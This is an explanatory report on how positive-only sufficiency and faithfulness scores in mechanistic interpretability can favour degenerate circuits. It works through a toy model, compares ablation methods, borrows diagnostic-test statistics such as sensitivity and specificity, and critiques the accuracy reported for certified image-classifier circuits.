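# How one-sided sufficiency metrics can make interpretability explanations look better than they are

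## Circuits, faithfulness scores and the four outcomes of a test

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Much of the work concerns circuits, which are subsets of a network's components or connections that researchers propose as the source of a given behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles in photographs or finishing a sentence with the right name. To test a proposed circuit, researchers usually disable the rest of the network and check whether the behaviour remains.

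The result depends on the inputs researchers choose for the check. For a crocodile circuit, a photograph of a crocodile is a positive case, meaning an input on which the behaviour should occur, and a photograph of a teapot is a negative case, on which it should not. Some published checks use only positive cases, which yields a one-sided score. A circuit that outputs "crocodile" for every photograph gets a perfect score on such a check. This circuit is degenerate, meaning that it scores well without distinguishing positive from negative cases. Diagnostic tests can have the same problem, since a test that comes back positive for everybody detects every patient who has the disease. Medical statistics has a standard set of quantities for describing this problem, and they apply to circuits with little change.

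### A network as a graph of components

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, describe a language model as a graph. Each node is an operation, and an edge from one node to another means that the second takes the first's output as input. Their nodes are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers, which process the information at each position. In an image classifier, the nodes can be channels, which each respond to some visual pattern. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the output, and the rest of the graph is its complement.

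Researchers who propose a circuit claim that a subgraph of the model produces one behaviour and that the rest of the model contributes little to it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a much-studied example in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 of the heads.

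A subgraph cannot run by itself, because its nodes still depend on outputs from nodes outside it. Researchers fill in these missing values by ablation, which replaces a component's output with one that carries no information about the model's current input. Three replacements are common.

- Zero ablation puts in the number zero.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over many inputs.
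- Resample ablation puts in the component's output on some other input, for instance the same sentence with different names.

Zero is an arbitrary choice. Later nodes may depend on a component's usual average as a constant offset, and Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Mean and resample ablation keep the network closer to its normal state, but they also remove less. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that both methods delete the information that varies across the chosen inputs and preserve whatever is constant across them. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead of their own task sentences. One name occurs twice in every task sentence, so an average over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which is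 half the solution. Similarly, an average over crocodile photographs may preserve what those photographs have in common.

The choice of ablation method can decide whether a circuit passes. In a LessWrong post, Niels and Iván describe a part of a network that outputs the same non-zero value for every task input. If this part is left out of the circuit and ablated to zero, the circuit is likely to score very badly. With resample ablation, the circuit scores very well because the replacement value equals the original. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that, in early experiments, patching in activations from other inputs made good scores much easier to get, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying on inspection. Mean ablation produced much more complete circuits.

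A circuit's apparent accuracy also depends on which edges the researcher keeps during the test. One can keep only the edges that the search selected, or keep every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one selected edge. The second method keeps many connections that nobody proposed as part of the circuit. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that the second method raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points on a copying task.

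### Sufficiency, necessity, completeness and minimality

A circuit is sufficient if it alone still produces the behaviour. Researchers test this by ablating the complement (the rest of the model) and checking whether the behaviour survives. A circuit is necessary if the behaviour disappears when they ablate the circuit and leave the complement running. Researchers can also test sufficiency in reverse by running the model on an altered input and restoring the original values inside the circuit. Miller and colleagues note that the reversed test differs because the restored signal can travel through edges outside the circuit, which helps the circuit produce the behaviour.

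Networks often have backup components, which makes it hard to show that a given part is necessary. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the chosen name to the output, the model's margin for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads that had not been copying the name began to do so. Wang and colleagues therefore added two further criteria. Below, m is any measure of performance on the task, C is the circuit and M is the full model.

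Completeness means that the circuit contains all the components the model uses for the task. Suppose a model runs two identical subcircuits side by side and answers correctly if either one succeeds. Either subcircuit is sufficient, but an explanation that names only one leaves out half the mechanism. A completeness test removes the same components from the circuit and the model, then compares their performance. For every subset K of the circuit, m(C without K) should stay close to m(M without K). If the circuit contains only the first subcircuit and K is all of it, removing K leaves the circuit empty, so it fails, while the model still works through the second subcircuit, and the gap is large. There are usually too many subsets to test them all. In the circuit of Wang and colleagues, removing random subsets or whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search for bad subsets found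 a gap of 3.09, against a full-model performance of 3.56.

Minimality means that the circuit contains no irrelevant components. Formally, for each node v, there must be a set K of other circuit nodes such that removing v after K changes performance substantially. Niels and Iván give a counterexample in which one node does the whole task and two others output +1 and −1, which cancel. The two cancelling nodes pass the test because removing either one alone ruins the sum, even though removing both changes nothing.

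*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses "completeness" in a second sense, to mean how well the circuit's complement performs alone. In this report's terms, that is a test of necessity. *RelP* (2025) uses the same definition, so an ideal circuit there scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. Low values are also better in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), where a completeness of 0.2 means that ablating the circuit cuts the probability of the right word to a fifth. Ablating 11 random neurons as a control left that probability at 0.998 of its original value.

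Researchers can compute every one of these measures on positive cases alone.

### What a faithfulness score compares

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. Wang and colleagues measured it with logits, the raw scores a model gives to candidate next words before turning them into probabilities. They subtracted the logit of the wrong name from that of the right name and averaged the difference over many sentences. The full model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

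A gap of 0.46 logits means little to someone working on another task. Marks and colleagues therefore use a normalised score:

F = (m_C − m_empty) / (m_M − m_empty)

Here m_C is the average performance with only the circuit intact, m_M is that of the full model, and m_empty is that of the empty circuit, meaning the model with every component ablated. Under mean ablation, the empty circuit still has general information about the task but none about the particular input, so m_empty serves as a baseline. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing beyond this baseline, and a score of 1 that it matches the full model's average. With Wang and colleagues' figures and a baseline of 0, F is 3.10/3.56, or 0.87. If the baseline were 1.0, the same circuit would score 2.10/2.56, or 0.82. The type of ablation therefore affects the score through both m_C and m_empty.

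F is a ratio and can go above 1. In *Sparse Transformer*, circuits of 20 neurons had an average faithfulness of 1.01. A circuit scores above 1 when the neurons outside it suppress the right answer on balance, so that ablating them helps. A circuit that scores 1.2 describes the model as inaccurately as one that scores 0.8.

Both formulas also compare averages, which can match by accident. If the model scores 4 and 2 on two prompts and the circuit scores 2 and 4, the averages are equal and F is 1, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. Shi and colleagues avoid this by measuring the distance between circuit and model on each prompt and then averaging the distances, which gives 2 in this example.

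A simpler measure is plain accuracy, the share of prompts or images that the circuit answers correctly. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use it for image classifiers in *Certified Circuits*. They look for a separate circuit for each class of picture, set the channels outside it to zero, and count how many pictures of that class the remaining network classifies correctly. Their circuit for the African crocodile reaches 94%. Unlike F, accuracy has no baseline, so it doesn't show what an empty circuit would have scored. It also doesn't include the full model's performance or the margin by which the right class won.

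Despite these differences, F and accuracy both reflect performance on negative cases only if the researcher includes some in the test set. The risk of a misleadingly high score is greatest when every item has the same correct answer. It is smaller when the correct answer changes from prompt to prompt, as it does with names, because a circuit that always gives the same answer will then get some prompts wrong. A search that rewards only one answer can also drift towards degenerate circuits.

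### The two-by-two table

A circuit for one class of picture, such as crocodiles, works like a medical test for one disease. The photograph corresponds to the patient, the crocodile to the disease, and the circuit's answer to the test result. The reference standard is whatever determines the correct answer for each photograph. Comparing the circuit's answer with the correct one gives four possible outcomes. A yes is a true positive if the correct answer is yes and a false positive if it is no. A no is a true negative if the correct answer is no and a false negative if it is yes.

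Sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers also call recall, is the share of positive cases that a test answers yes. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it answers no. (Task specificity is a different concept, which concerns whether a circuit serves one task and not others.) Sensitivity and specificity are measured on separate groups of cases. *When Bayes goes bad* (Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes the calibration of a Covid-19 antibody test. Of 102 blood specimens from people with a confirmed infection, 97 tested positive, a sensitivity of 95.1%. Of 800 specimens donated in May 2019, before the pandemic, 797 tested negative, a specificity of 99.6%. Testing more infected patients would not have shown how often the test gives false positives.

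A test set contains 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show a crocodile. Circuit A outputs "crocodile" for every photograph. Circuit B detects 90 of the crocodiles and gives a false alarm on 18 of the other 900 photographs.

| | Crocodile (100 pictures) | No crocodile (900 pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit answers yes | True positives: A 100, B 90 | False positives: A 900, B 18 |
| Circuit answers no | False negatives: A 0, B 10 | True negatives: A 0, B 882 |

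The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of positive cases in the population where someone will use the result. Here it is 10%. All the other rates can be calculated from the four counts. In the last column of the next table, circuit B has the same sensitivity and specificity, but the base rate is 1 in 1,000.

| Rate | How to compute it | A | B | B at a base rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
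| Sensitivity | true positives / all positive cases | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | true negatives / all negative cases | 0% | 98% | 98% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of sensitivity and specificity | 50% | 94% | 94% |
| Youden's J | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Positive likelihood ratio | sensitivity / (1 − specificity) | 1 | 45 | 45 |
| Accuracy | correct answers / all cases | 10% | 97.2% | 98.0% |
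| Positive predictive value | true positives / all yes answers | 10% | 83% | 4.3% |

A score on the crocodile pictures alone ranks A first, with 100% against B's 90%. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives accuracy as the base rate times sensitivity, plus (1 − the base rate) times specificity. In a set that contains only crocodiles, the base rate is 1, so the second term is zero and accuracy equals sensitivity. B is ahead on every other rate in the table.

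Accuracy on a mixed set can mislead in the opposite direction. Baygin and colleagues consider a rule that always answers no. If 1% of cases are positive, the rule is right 99% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as circuit A's. Youden's J makes the correction on a different scale, where any rule that ignores the case scores 0 and a perfect rule scores 1. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* (Silveira, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) treats a J significantly above 0 as the minimum for calling something a diagnostic test. The positive likelihood ratio is how many times as often a yes occurs among positive cases as among negative ones. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* describes a test with a ratio of 1 as "useless".

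The positive predictive value, which machine-learning researchers call precision, is the share of yes answers that are correct. Users often want to know this figure, which depends on the base rate. Suppose circuit B has to search 100,000 photographs, of which 100 show crocodiles. It still finds 90 of them, but it also wrongly says yes to 2% of the other 99,900, or 1,998 pictures. Only 90 of its 2,088 yes answers are right, or about 4%. The likelihood ratio is a quicker way to get the same result. The odds that a picture shows a crocodile start at 1 to 999, and a yes multiplies them by 45, giving odds of 45 to 999, or a probability of 4.3%. A base rate of 1 in 1,000 is not unusual for an image classifier, since it is the share of each class in a test set with a thousand equally common classes.

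Some medical tests closely resemble circuit B. *Disease Prevalence Matters* (Lau and Aw, 2021) describes a Covid-19 antibody test with a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 98.0%. Where one person in a thousand has the condition, the test's predictive value is 4.2%. A better test, an HIV assay described by Silveira and colleagues, has a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 98.5%. In a general population with a prevalence of 0.24%, about 14% of people who test positive are infected. Among intravenous drug users in Brazil, where the prevalence is 23.1%, the figure is 95%. Silveira and colleagues conclude that a predictive value is valid only if the table used to calculate it has the same share of positive cases as the population in question. Likewise, circuit B's 83% holds for collections in which one picture in ten shows a crocodile.

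A test's sensitivity and specificity can change with the cases it is used on. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls them generally stable, whereas *STARD 2015*, a guideline for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, states that they are not fixed and vary with the setting and the kind of patient. Both can be right, because the two rates stay the same when only the proportion of positive cases changes but may shift when the cases themselves are different. Circuit B could reject 98% of pictures of teapots and lorries but far fewer pictures of alligators, so its specificity means little unless we know which negative cases were used to measure it.

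### True labels and the model's own answers

Researchers use two reference standards for circuits. The first is the true label, which makes a case positive if the picture shows a crocodile. The second is the full model's answer, which makes a case positive if the intact network outputs "crocodile", whether or not that is correct. The two standards agree only where the model makes no mistakes.

The same "yes" answer can therefore be a hit by one standard and a false alarm by the other. Suppose the full model recognises 78 of the 100 crocodiles and circuit B recognises 90. On at least 12 pictures, the circuit's answer is yes and the model's is no. These answers are correct by the true label, but they are errors if the circuit is meant to explain what the model does. The figure of 78 matches the experiments of Anani and colleagues on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. There,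 the full model names 78% of the pictures correctly on average, and the best circuits name 95% of the pictures of their own class, so circuit and model must disagree on at least 17% of the pictures.

Whether that counts for or against the circuits depends on their purpose. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers use "faithfulness" for two aims. One is to find the components that help the model do the task. The other is to find every component that affects the model's behaviour, including those that hurt its performance. They regard both aims as legitimate and score each separately, computing both scores from F over a range of circuit sizes. The first score rises without limit as F rises. The second measures the distance of F from 1 and is best at 0, so it penalises a circuit for outperforming the model.

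When the goal is to explain how a network works, the model's own answer is the better standard, because the model's mistakes are part of what needs explaining. The true label suits someone who wants to use the circuit itself as a classifier. Sensitivity and specificity can differ between the two standards, so either figure is hard to interpret unless the researcher states which standard was used. *STARD 2015* recommends that medical studies also state their standard.

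## How a circuit that always answers yes can get a perfect score

An automated search can return a circuit like circuit A from the crocodile example, which gives the same answer to every photograph, even though nobody would deliberately propose one. Many searches keep removing parts of a network as long as some score stays high. If only positive cases count towards the score, the search can remove the parts that let the network answer no, and the score won't fall. The toy model below, invented for this report with numbers that keep the arithmetic short, is small enough to show this in full.

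### Three components and eight circuits

The model takes a picture as input, adds up the outputs of its three components and answers yes if the total is above 0.

- b is a constant bias of +1.
- d is a detector, which outputs +2 if the object is in the picture and +0.5 if it is absent.
- n is a constant suppressor of −2.

With the object present, the total is 1 + 2 − 2 = +1, so the model answers yes. With the object absent, the total is 1 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the model answers no. The model is correct in both cases, so both reference standards agree. The next table lists every possible circuit under zero ablation, where the components outside the circuit output 0.

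| Circuit | Total, object present | Total, object absent | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| b | +1 | +1 | 100% | 0% |
| d | +2 | +0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| n | −2 | −2 | 0% | 100% |
| b, d | +3 | +1.5 | 100% | 0% |
| b, n | −1 | −1 | 0% | 100% |
| d, n | 0 | −1.5 | 0% | 100% |
| b, d, n | +1 | −0.5 | 100% | 100% |

Four circuits get a perfect score on the positive cases, but three of them answer yes to everything. Only the full model distinguishes the two kinds of picture. A researcher who wants the smallest circuit with a perfect score will choose {b} or {d}. The output of {b} doesn't depend on the picture. Circuit {d} contains the component that responds to the object, but without n its total never falls to 0.

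Listing every circuit is practical only in tiny networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) counts the circuits that perfectly reproduce a logic gate in small trained networks. Even there, the search covers only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the components, because there are too many combinations to check them all. For larger networks, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) describe the standard greedy shortcut in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. It starts from the full model, goes through the components in a fixed order, and deletes each one if the circuit stays faithful without it.

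In the toy model, if faithfulness means answering yes on positive cases, greedy pruning always removes n first, whatever order it tests the components in. This is because deleting b or d from the full model turns the yes into a no, while deleting n raises the total from +1 to +3. Once n is gone, either b or d alone is enough for a yes. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate and show that the smallest faithful circuit keeps only one input to each OR gate. A single greedy pass may stop at {b, d}, but repeated passes end at {b} or {d}.

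A guarantee that the circuit is minimal would not help. Hadad and colleagues define four grades of minimality, and {b} and {d} both meet the strictest, which requires that no faithful circuit in the network has fewer components.

Something similar can happen in trained networks. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, studied searches for a small set of neurons that preserves an image classifier's response to one picture. Setting some neurons to zero changes the inputs to later ones, which can switch on neurons that were silent in the intact network. To show how far the search objective lets this go, they wrote a deliberately perverse search that never removes a silent neuron. When it kept 10% of the network, about 69% of those neurons had originally been silent. The figure was about 8% for a published method with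 its usual starting values, which is a better guide to what an ordinary search does.

### Ablating with values from a negative case

The strongest defence of current practice is that many researchers don't ablate to zero. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) defines a task by two sets of prompts, one in which the behaviour occurs and one in which it doesn't. Its search method, ACDC, works backwards from the output. It tries replacing the value on each edge with the value from a prompt in the second set, and removes the edge if the output barely changes. Negative cases therefore enter the test through the replacement values, even though every scored prompt is a positive case.

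This contrast fixes the problem in the toy model. Each component outside the circuit now takes the value it has on a picture without the object. b and n are constant, so they contribute +1 and −2 whether or not they belong to the circuit. Leaving out d fixes its value at +0.5, so every circuit without d totals −0.5 on every picture and answers no, and {b} now fails. Every circuit with d behaves exactly like the full model. The smallest of these is {d}, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 100%. The same search and positive-only score now pick out the component that responds to the object.

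Subtracting the empty circuit's score can also remove a constant bias, but only if the ablation leaves b's contribution in the empty circuit. Suppose the normalised score F measures performance by the total on positive cases. Under zero ablation, the empty circuit scores 0, so {b} gets a perfect (1 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 1. If ablated components instead take their values from a negative case, the empty circuit scores −0.5, so {b} gets 0 and {d} gets 1.

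Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I2*, part of a set of criteria for interpretability claims, instead subtracts the model's score on an altered input from both the circuit's score and the full model's score before dividing, and gives 70% recovery as a standard threshold. In the toy model, the altered input scores −0.5. Under zero ablation, {b} therefore gets (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 1, or 100% recovery, and passes.

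Whether mean ablation helps depends on which pictures go into the average. If a share p of them show the object, the average output of d is 0.5 + 1.5p, and the empty circuit totals −0.5 + 1.5p. When more than a third of the pictures show the object, this total is above 0, so the empty circuit answers yes to everything and gets 100% plain accuracy on positive cases. F corrects for this when half the pictures show the object, because the empty circuit scores +0.25 and subtracting this brings {b} down to 0. If every picture in the average shows the object, the empty circuit scores the same as the full model and F is 0 divided by 0.

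Experiments give the defence some support. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC and two other search methods on networks they had reset, which left no trained behaviour to find. With zero ablation, the two other methods could still improve their scores on these networks. With values from other prompts instead of zeros, only one of them could, and by less. The researchers took this as a sign that these methods are somewhat prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

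The contrast does narrow what the circuit explains. {d} works only because b and n keep running outside it and set the threshold that d has to cross. Miller and colleagues describe a similar case in a tiny transformer, where one connection matters only because it carries constant position information. That connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, and they conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". {d} is therefore a fair explanation of why the model treats two kinds of picture differently, as long as the researcher states that the threshold is set outside the circuit.

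### Lookalikes and omitted inhibition

The repaired search has so far covered only one kind of negative case, a plain background. Suppose d also outputs +2 on lookalikes, as a crocodile detector might on alligators, and a fourth component, an inhibitor i, outputs −2 on lookalikes and 0 on everything else. The full model rejects lookalikes because its total is 1 + 2 − 2 − 2 = −1. The table shows the totals for the full model and three circuits. The second column gives the picture that supplies the values for components outside the circuit.

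| Circuit | Replacement values from | Object | Plain background | Lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | (none needed) | +1, yes | −0.5, no | −1, no |
| d | plain background | +1, yes | −0.5, no | +1, yes |
| i | lookalike | +1, yes | +1, yes | −1, no |
| d, i | either | +1, yes | −0.5, no | −1, no |

With replacement values from a plain background, the search still returns {d}. This circuit has the same total as the full model on every picture of the object and every background, because i outputs 0 on those pictures and leaving it out changes nothing. Its specificity is 100% on backgrounds but 0% on lookalikes, all of which it accepts.

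When the replacement values come from a lookalike, the search misses d, because d is +2 on both the object and the lookalike and replacing it changes nothing. The smallest passing circuit is then {i}, which rejects lookalikes but accepts every plain background. Only a search that requires the circuit to pass with both kinds of replacement returns {d, i}, which agrees with the full model on all three kinds of picture. The replacement pictures need to cover every kind of negative case that matters, because replacement can only reveal components whose outputs differ between the scored picture and the picture that supplies the replacement values.

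Image classifiers contain this kind of inhibition. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons and channels that respond less when some pattern is present. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier's output, they took the 100 pictures that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch chosen because it activated the channel least. In ResNet-50, the corresponding averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The random patch is a control, and it shows that merely disturbing the picture has little effect.

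Many of the suppressing patterns came from closely related classes. For example, a channel that helps the network recognise Border collies responded less to parts of Leonbergers, another dog breed. Hesse and colleagues found this by inspecting individual channels, so their work doesn't show how common this is. They also point out that such patterns are usually missing from pictures of the target class. An analysis that uses only those pictures will therefore tend to miss them.

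Another of their experiments shows how large the resulting blind spot can be. They trained a classifier for skin lesions on pictures where every benign lesion, and no malignant one, had a colourful patch beside it. A standard correction then discouraged the network from using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. The corrected network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one, because the patch still suppressed the answer "malignant". A test on malignant lesions without patches would have missed this failure. Extending the correction to cover suppression raised the 17% to 43%.

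Language models have inhibitory parts too. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines attention heads in GPT-2 small that lower the right answer's score on narrow task datasets. On the model's general training text, at least 76.9% of one such head's effect is to lower the score of words that the model is about to copy from earlier in the text. On the narrow task, such a head looks merely harmful, so a search that rewards right answers may drop it.

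A search can also remove inhibition that the task needs. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) examines heads that stop GPT-2 small from choosing the wrong name in indirect object identification. A fast search method that estimates the importance of each connection separately gave these heads low scores and dropped some of them when the circuit had to be small. Removing fewer connections at first, then running a slower search, kept them.

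### When one-sided scoring fails

The toy model's degenerate circuits depend on three conditions. First, the same output counts as correct on every scored input. If the test set also included an equal number of plain backgrounds, {b} would score 50% instead of 100%.

Second, the search optimises the one-sided score, or the researcher uses that score to choose between candidate circuits. If the researcher instead traces a circuit by other means and computes the score only afterwards, the score is still weak evidence, but it hasn't favoured circuits that always give the same answer during selection.

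Third, the search rewards small circuits. Without this reward, the full model ties with {b} at 100%, and there is no reason to remove n. But if the score grows with the margin of the yes, {b, d} beats the full model, because its total is +3 and the full model's is +1. The search then drops n even without a reward for small circuits.

A search may return a good circuit even when all three conditions hold, as it did when the replacement values came from a plain background. The lookalike problem can also remain when the test set includes negatives. For example, {d} would score 100% on any mixture of objects and plain backgrounds.

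Many language tasks, including indirect object identification, don't meet the first condition because the right answer changes from prompt to prompt. But in some tasks, one answer can be correct for many different prompts. Conmy and colleagues describe a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", and any two-digit ending above 17 counts as correct. The score is the probability of endings that are high enough minus the probability of those that are too low. A circuit that always outputs "99" would get a perfect score for every starting year that ends in 98 or less.

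Other shortcuts use the prompt without doing the whole task. If the right name came first in every sentence, a circuit that copied the first name would score 100%. The standard dataset for indirect object identification uses both orders, and if they are equally common, copying the first name gets only half the prompts right. The usual score also compares only the two names in the sentence, so a circuit can do well without the part of the model that determines whether the next word should be a name. Because the task's prompts all call for a name, testing on them won't show whether the circuit also favours a name where the sentence calls for a verb.

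### Necessity tests and full output distributions

Some tests that are stricter than counting right answers, such as necessity tests, can also use only positive cases. Under zero ablation, removing b from the full toy model lowers the total on positive cases from +1 to 0, and removing d lowers it to −1. Either removal changes the answer to no, so {b} and {d} both pass as necessary, as does {b, d}. The suppressor n appears unnecessary because the model still answers yes without it.

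The circuit {b} even passes all three tests that Wang and colleagues proposed. It is faithful, since its total of +1 equals the full model's. It is minimal, since removing b leaves nothing that could answer yes. It is also complete by their definition, because removing b leaves a total of 0 in both the circuit and the model. This exact match depends on the numbers chosen for the toy model, but the underlying weakness is more general. As Niels and Iván point out, the completeness test only removes components, so it can't show that adding some would improve the circuit.

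Replacement values from a plain background make the necessity test more useful, because removing b then changes nothing and {b} fails. But {d} still passes in the version with lookalikes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports a related limit in trained language models. Circuits made of whole components passed necessity tests, but ablating them damaged other tasks as much as their own, so they lacked task specificity.

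A second option is to compare the circuit's full output distribution with the model's instead of checking only the top answer. In the toy model, the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) converts each total t into a probability of yes. On positive cases, the full model gives yes a probability of 73%. Under zero ablation, {d} gives 88% and {b, d} gives 95%, so both now look wrong. But {b} gives exactly 73%, so this stricter test selects the one circuit that ignores the picture.

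That happens because every positive case in the toy model is identical. If the detector's output varied from +1.5 to +2.5 between pictures of the object, the full model's probability would range from 62% to 82%, while {b}'s would stay at 73%. Comparing the two picture by picture would reveal this difference, although comparing average totals might not. Comparing distributions can therefore detect constant answers when the model's confidence varies.

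Matching the full distribution helps less with inhibition. Conmy and colleagues found that, on indirect object identification, searches that optimised the margin between the two names never recovered the heads that push against the right answer. Searches that matched the full distribution recovered these heads only at thresholds small enough to keep connections with even slight effects.

In the toy model, no threshold would be small enough to reject {d}. When the replacement values come from a plain background, {d} gives the same total as the full model on every picture of the object, however much the detector's output varies. Removing i from the full model also has no effect on these pictures. On a lookalike, removing i raises the total from −1 to +1, which changes the answer from no to yes.

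## Image classifiers: circuits scored only on pictures of their own class

In research on image classifiers, all three conditions for degenerate circuits can hold at once. Each class gets its own circuit, every test picture for that circuit has the same correct answer, and researchers look for a small circuit with a high score. For example, *Certified Circuits*, by Anani and colleagues, reports scores for both the circuits and the full network on five test sets, and the circuits outscore the network on all five.

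### Voting on each channel

The paper addresses a different weakness, the instability of circuit searches. Swapping a few example pictures for others of the same class may produce a quite different circuit. Anani and colleagues therefore run an existing search many times and keep only the channels it selects almost every time.

The main experiments use ResNet-101, a standard image classifier, where a circuit can include any of 3,840 channels at four points along the network. The existing search uses 50 pictures of one class to score each channel, by default with a gradient-based estimate of its relevance, and keeps the highest-scoring fraction at each point. The certified version adds four steps.

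1. Delete each picture with a probability of 60%, which leaves about 20 of the 50.
2. Run the search on the remaining pictures and note which channels it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count each channel's votes.
4. Include a channel if its share of the votes is reliably above 95%, and exclude it if the share is reliably below 5%. In between, the method abstains, which also keeps the channel out of the circuit.

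A theorem then gives the number of edits that each decision can withstand, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one picture. For a vote threshold τ and a deletion probability p, the number is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so r is 1. Random deletion removes the edited picture in 60% of the runs, so one edit can change the outcome in at most 40%. A channel that starts with more than 95% of the votes therefore keeps more than 55%. Larger sets of pictures allow stronger guarantees. With 1,000 pictures per class, circuits certified against 59 edits still scored above the uncertified baseline on every test set.

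Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit doesn't change under such edits, but their proof guarantees only that the majority vote stays the same. Suppose the search selects a channel whenever at least one of six particular pictures survives the deletion. That happens in 1 − 0.6⁶ = 95.3% of runs, so the circuit includes the channel. Removing one of the six pictures lowers the share to 92.2%, so the method abstains and the channel drops out. The proof does rule out one edit turning a certified inclusion into a majority for exclusion.

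Under either version, the guarantee covers which channels belong to the circuit. It doesn't cover whether the circuit can distinguish crocodiles from teapots, because the search for a crocodile circuit uses only pictures of crocodiles. If a search returned the toy model's constant circuit {b} on every run, b would get 100% of the votes and a certificate.

### What the accuracy score measures

Anani and colleagues average each circuit's accuracy on its own class over all classes, and call the result circuit-class accuracy, or cACC:

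cACC = average over classes c of (class-c pictures that circuit c labels c / all class-c pictures)

The table shows the results for ResNet-101. ImageNet-A contains photographs that are hard for classifiers, OOD-CV shows objects from six classes in unusual poses and settings, and ImageNet-C here means slightly blurred pictures. ImageNet-O is a special case, discussed below. The baseline is the same search without certification. The last three columns follow from the paper's figures or from the definition of the score, and are not reported in the paper itself.

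| Test set | Full model | Baseline circuits | Certified circuits | Circuit that always answers c | Certified circuits and model disagree on at least | Share of the model's noes that certified circuits can match, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 17% | 23% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 87% | 6% |
| OOD-CV | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 73% | 9% |
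| ImageNet-C | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 35% | 19% |
| ImageNet-O | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 17% | 11% |

Anani and colleagues present cACC as a measure of sufficiency but describe it as the "preservation of model predictions", which is faithfulness. The two are nearly the same when the model is nearly always right, but the model misclassifies nearly all the images in ImageNet-A.

This results from how Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built the dataset in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes and deleted every picture that ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-101, classified correctly. They also deleted those where ResNet-50 gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, then picked clear photographs by hand from the rest. They kept 80 of the 81,413 dragonfly pictures.

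ResNet-101 gives the correct class for 7% of such pictures, and the certified circuits give it for 94%, so the circuits must differ from the model on at least 87% of them. A circuit that copied the model perfectly would score 0.07, so the score can't measure faithfulness to the model on this dataset. With a baseline of 0, the normalised score F would be 0.94/0.07, or about 13, where 1 is ideal.

The last column of the table uses the model's own output as the reference standard, so the 93% of ImageNet-A pictures that the model doesn't label c are negative cases. The circuits output "not c" for only 6% of all the pictures, so they can match the model on at most 6 of every 93 negative cases, a specificity of at most about 6%. On all five test sets, the uncertified baseline labels pictures c at a rate closer to the model's, so comparing the methods on faithfulness would reverse the paper's ranking.

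The 0.94 also isn't comparable with an ordinary classification score, because Anani and colleagues show each picture only to the circuit for its own class. A person or an intact network has to choose between many classes, but here the choice of circuit already contains the answer, and the circuit is right whenever it accepts the picture. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% of ImageNet-A right, and the best network they tested got 28.2%. If the circuits' 94% were the same kind of figure, deleting two thirds of the channels from an ordinary classifier would have taken it past human performance.

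For ImageNet, Anani and colleagues tested each circuit on the same 50 pictures they had used to find it, so the 0.95 may partly reflect a fit to those pictures. That fit can't explain the results on ImageNet-A, which has different photographs. The researchers also tried many circuit sizes and reported the highest score for each test set. This raised the scores of both baseline and certified circuits, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but it means that a one-sided score determined which circuits appear in the table.

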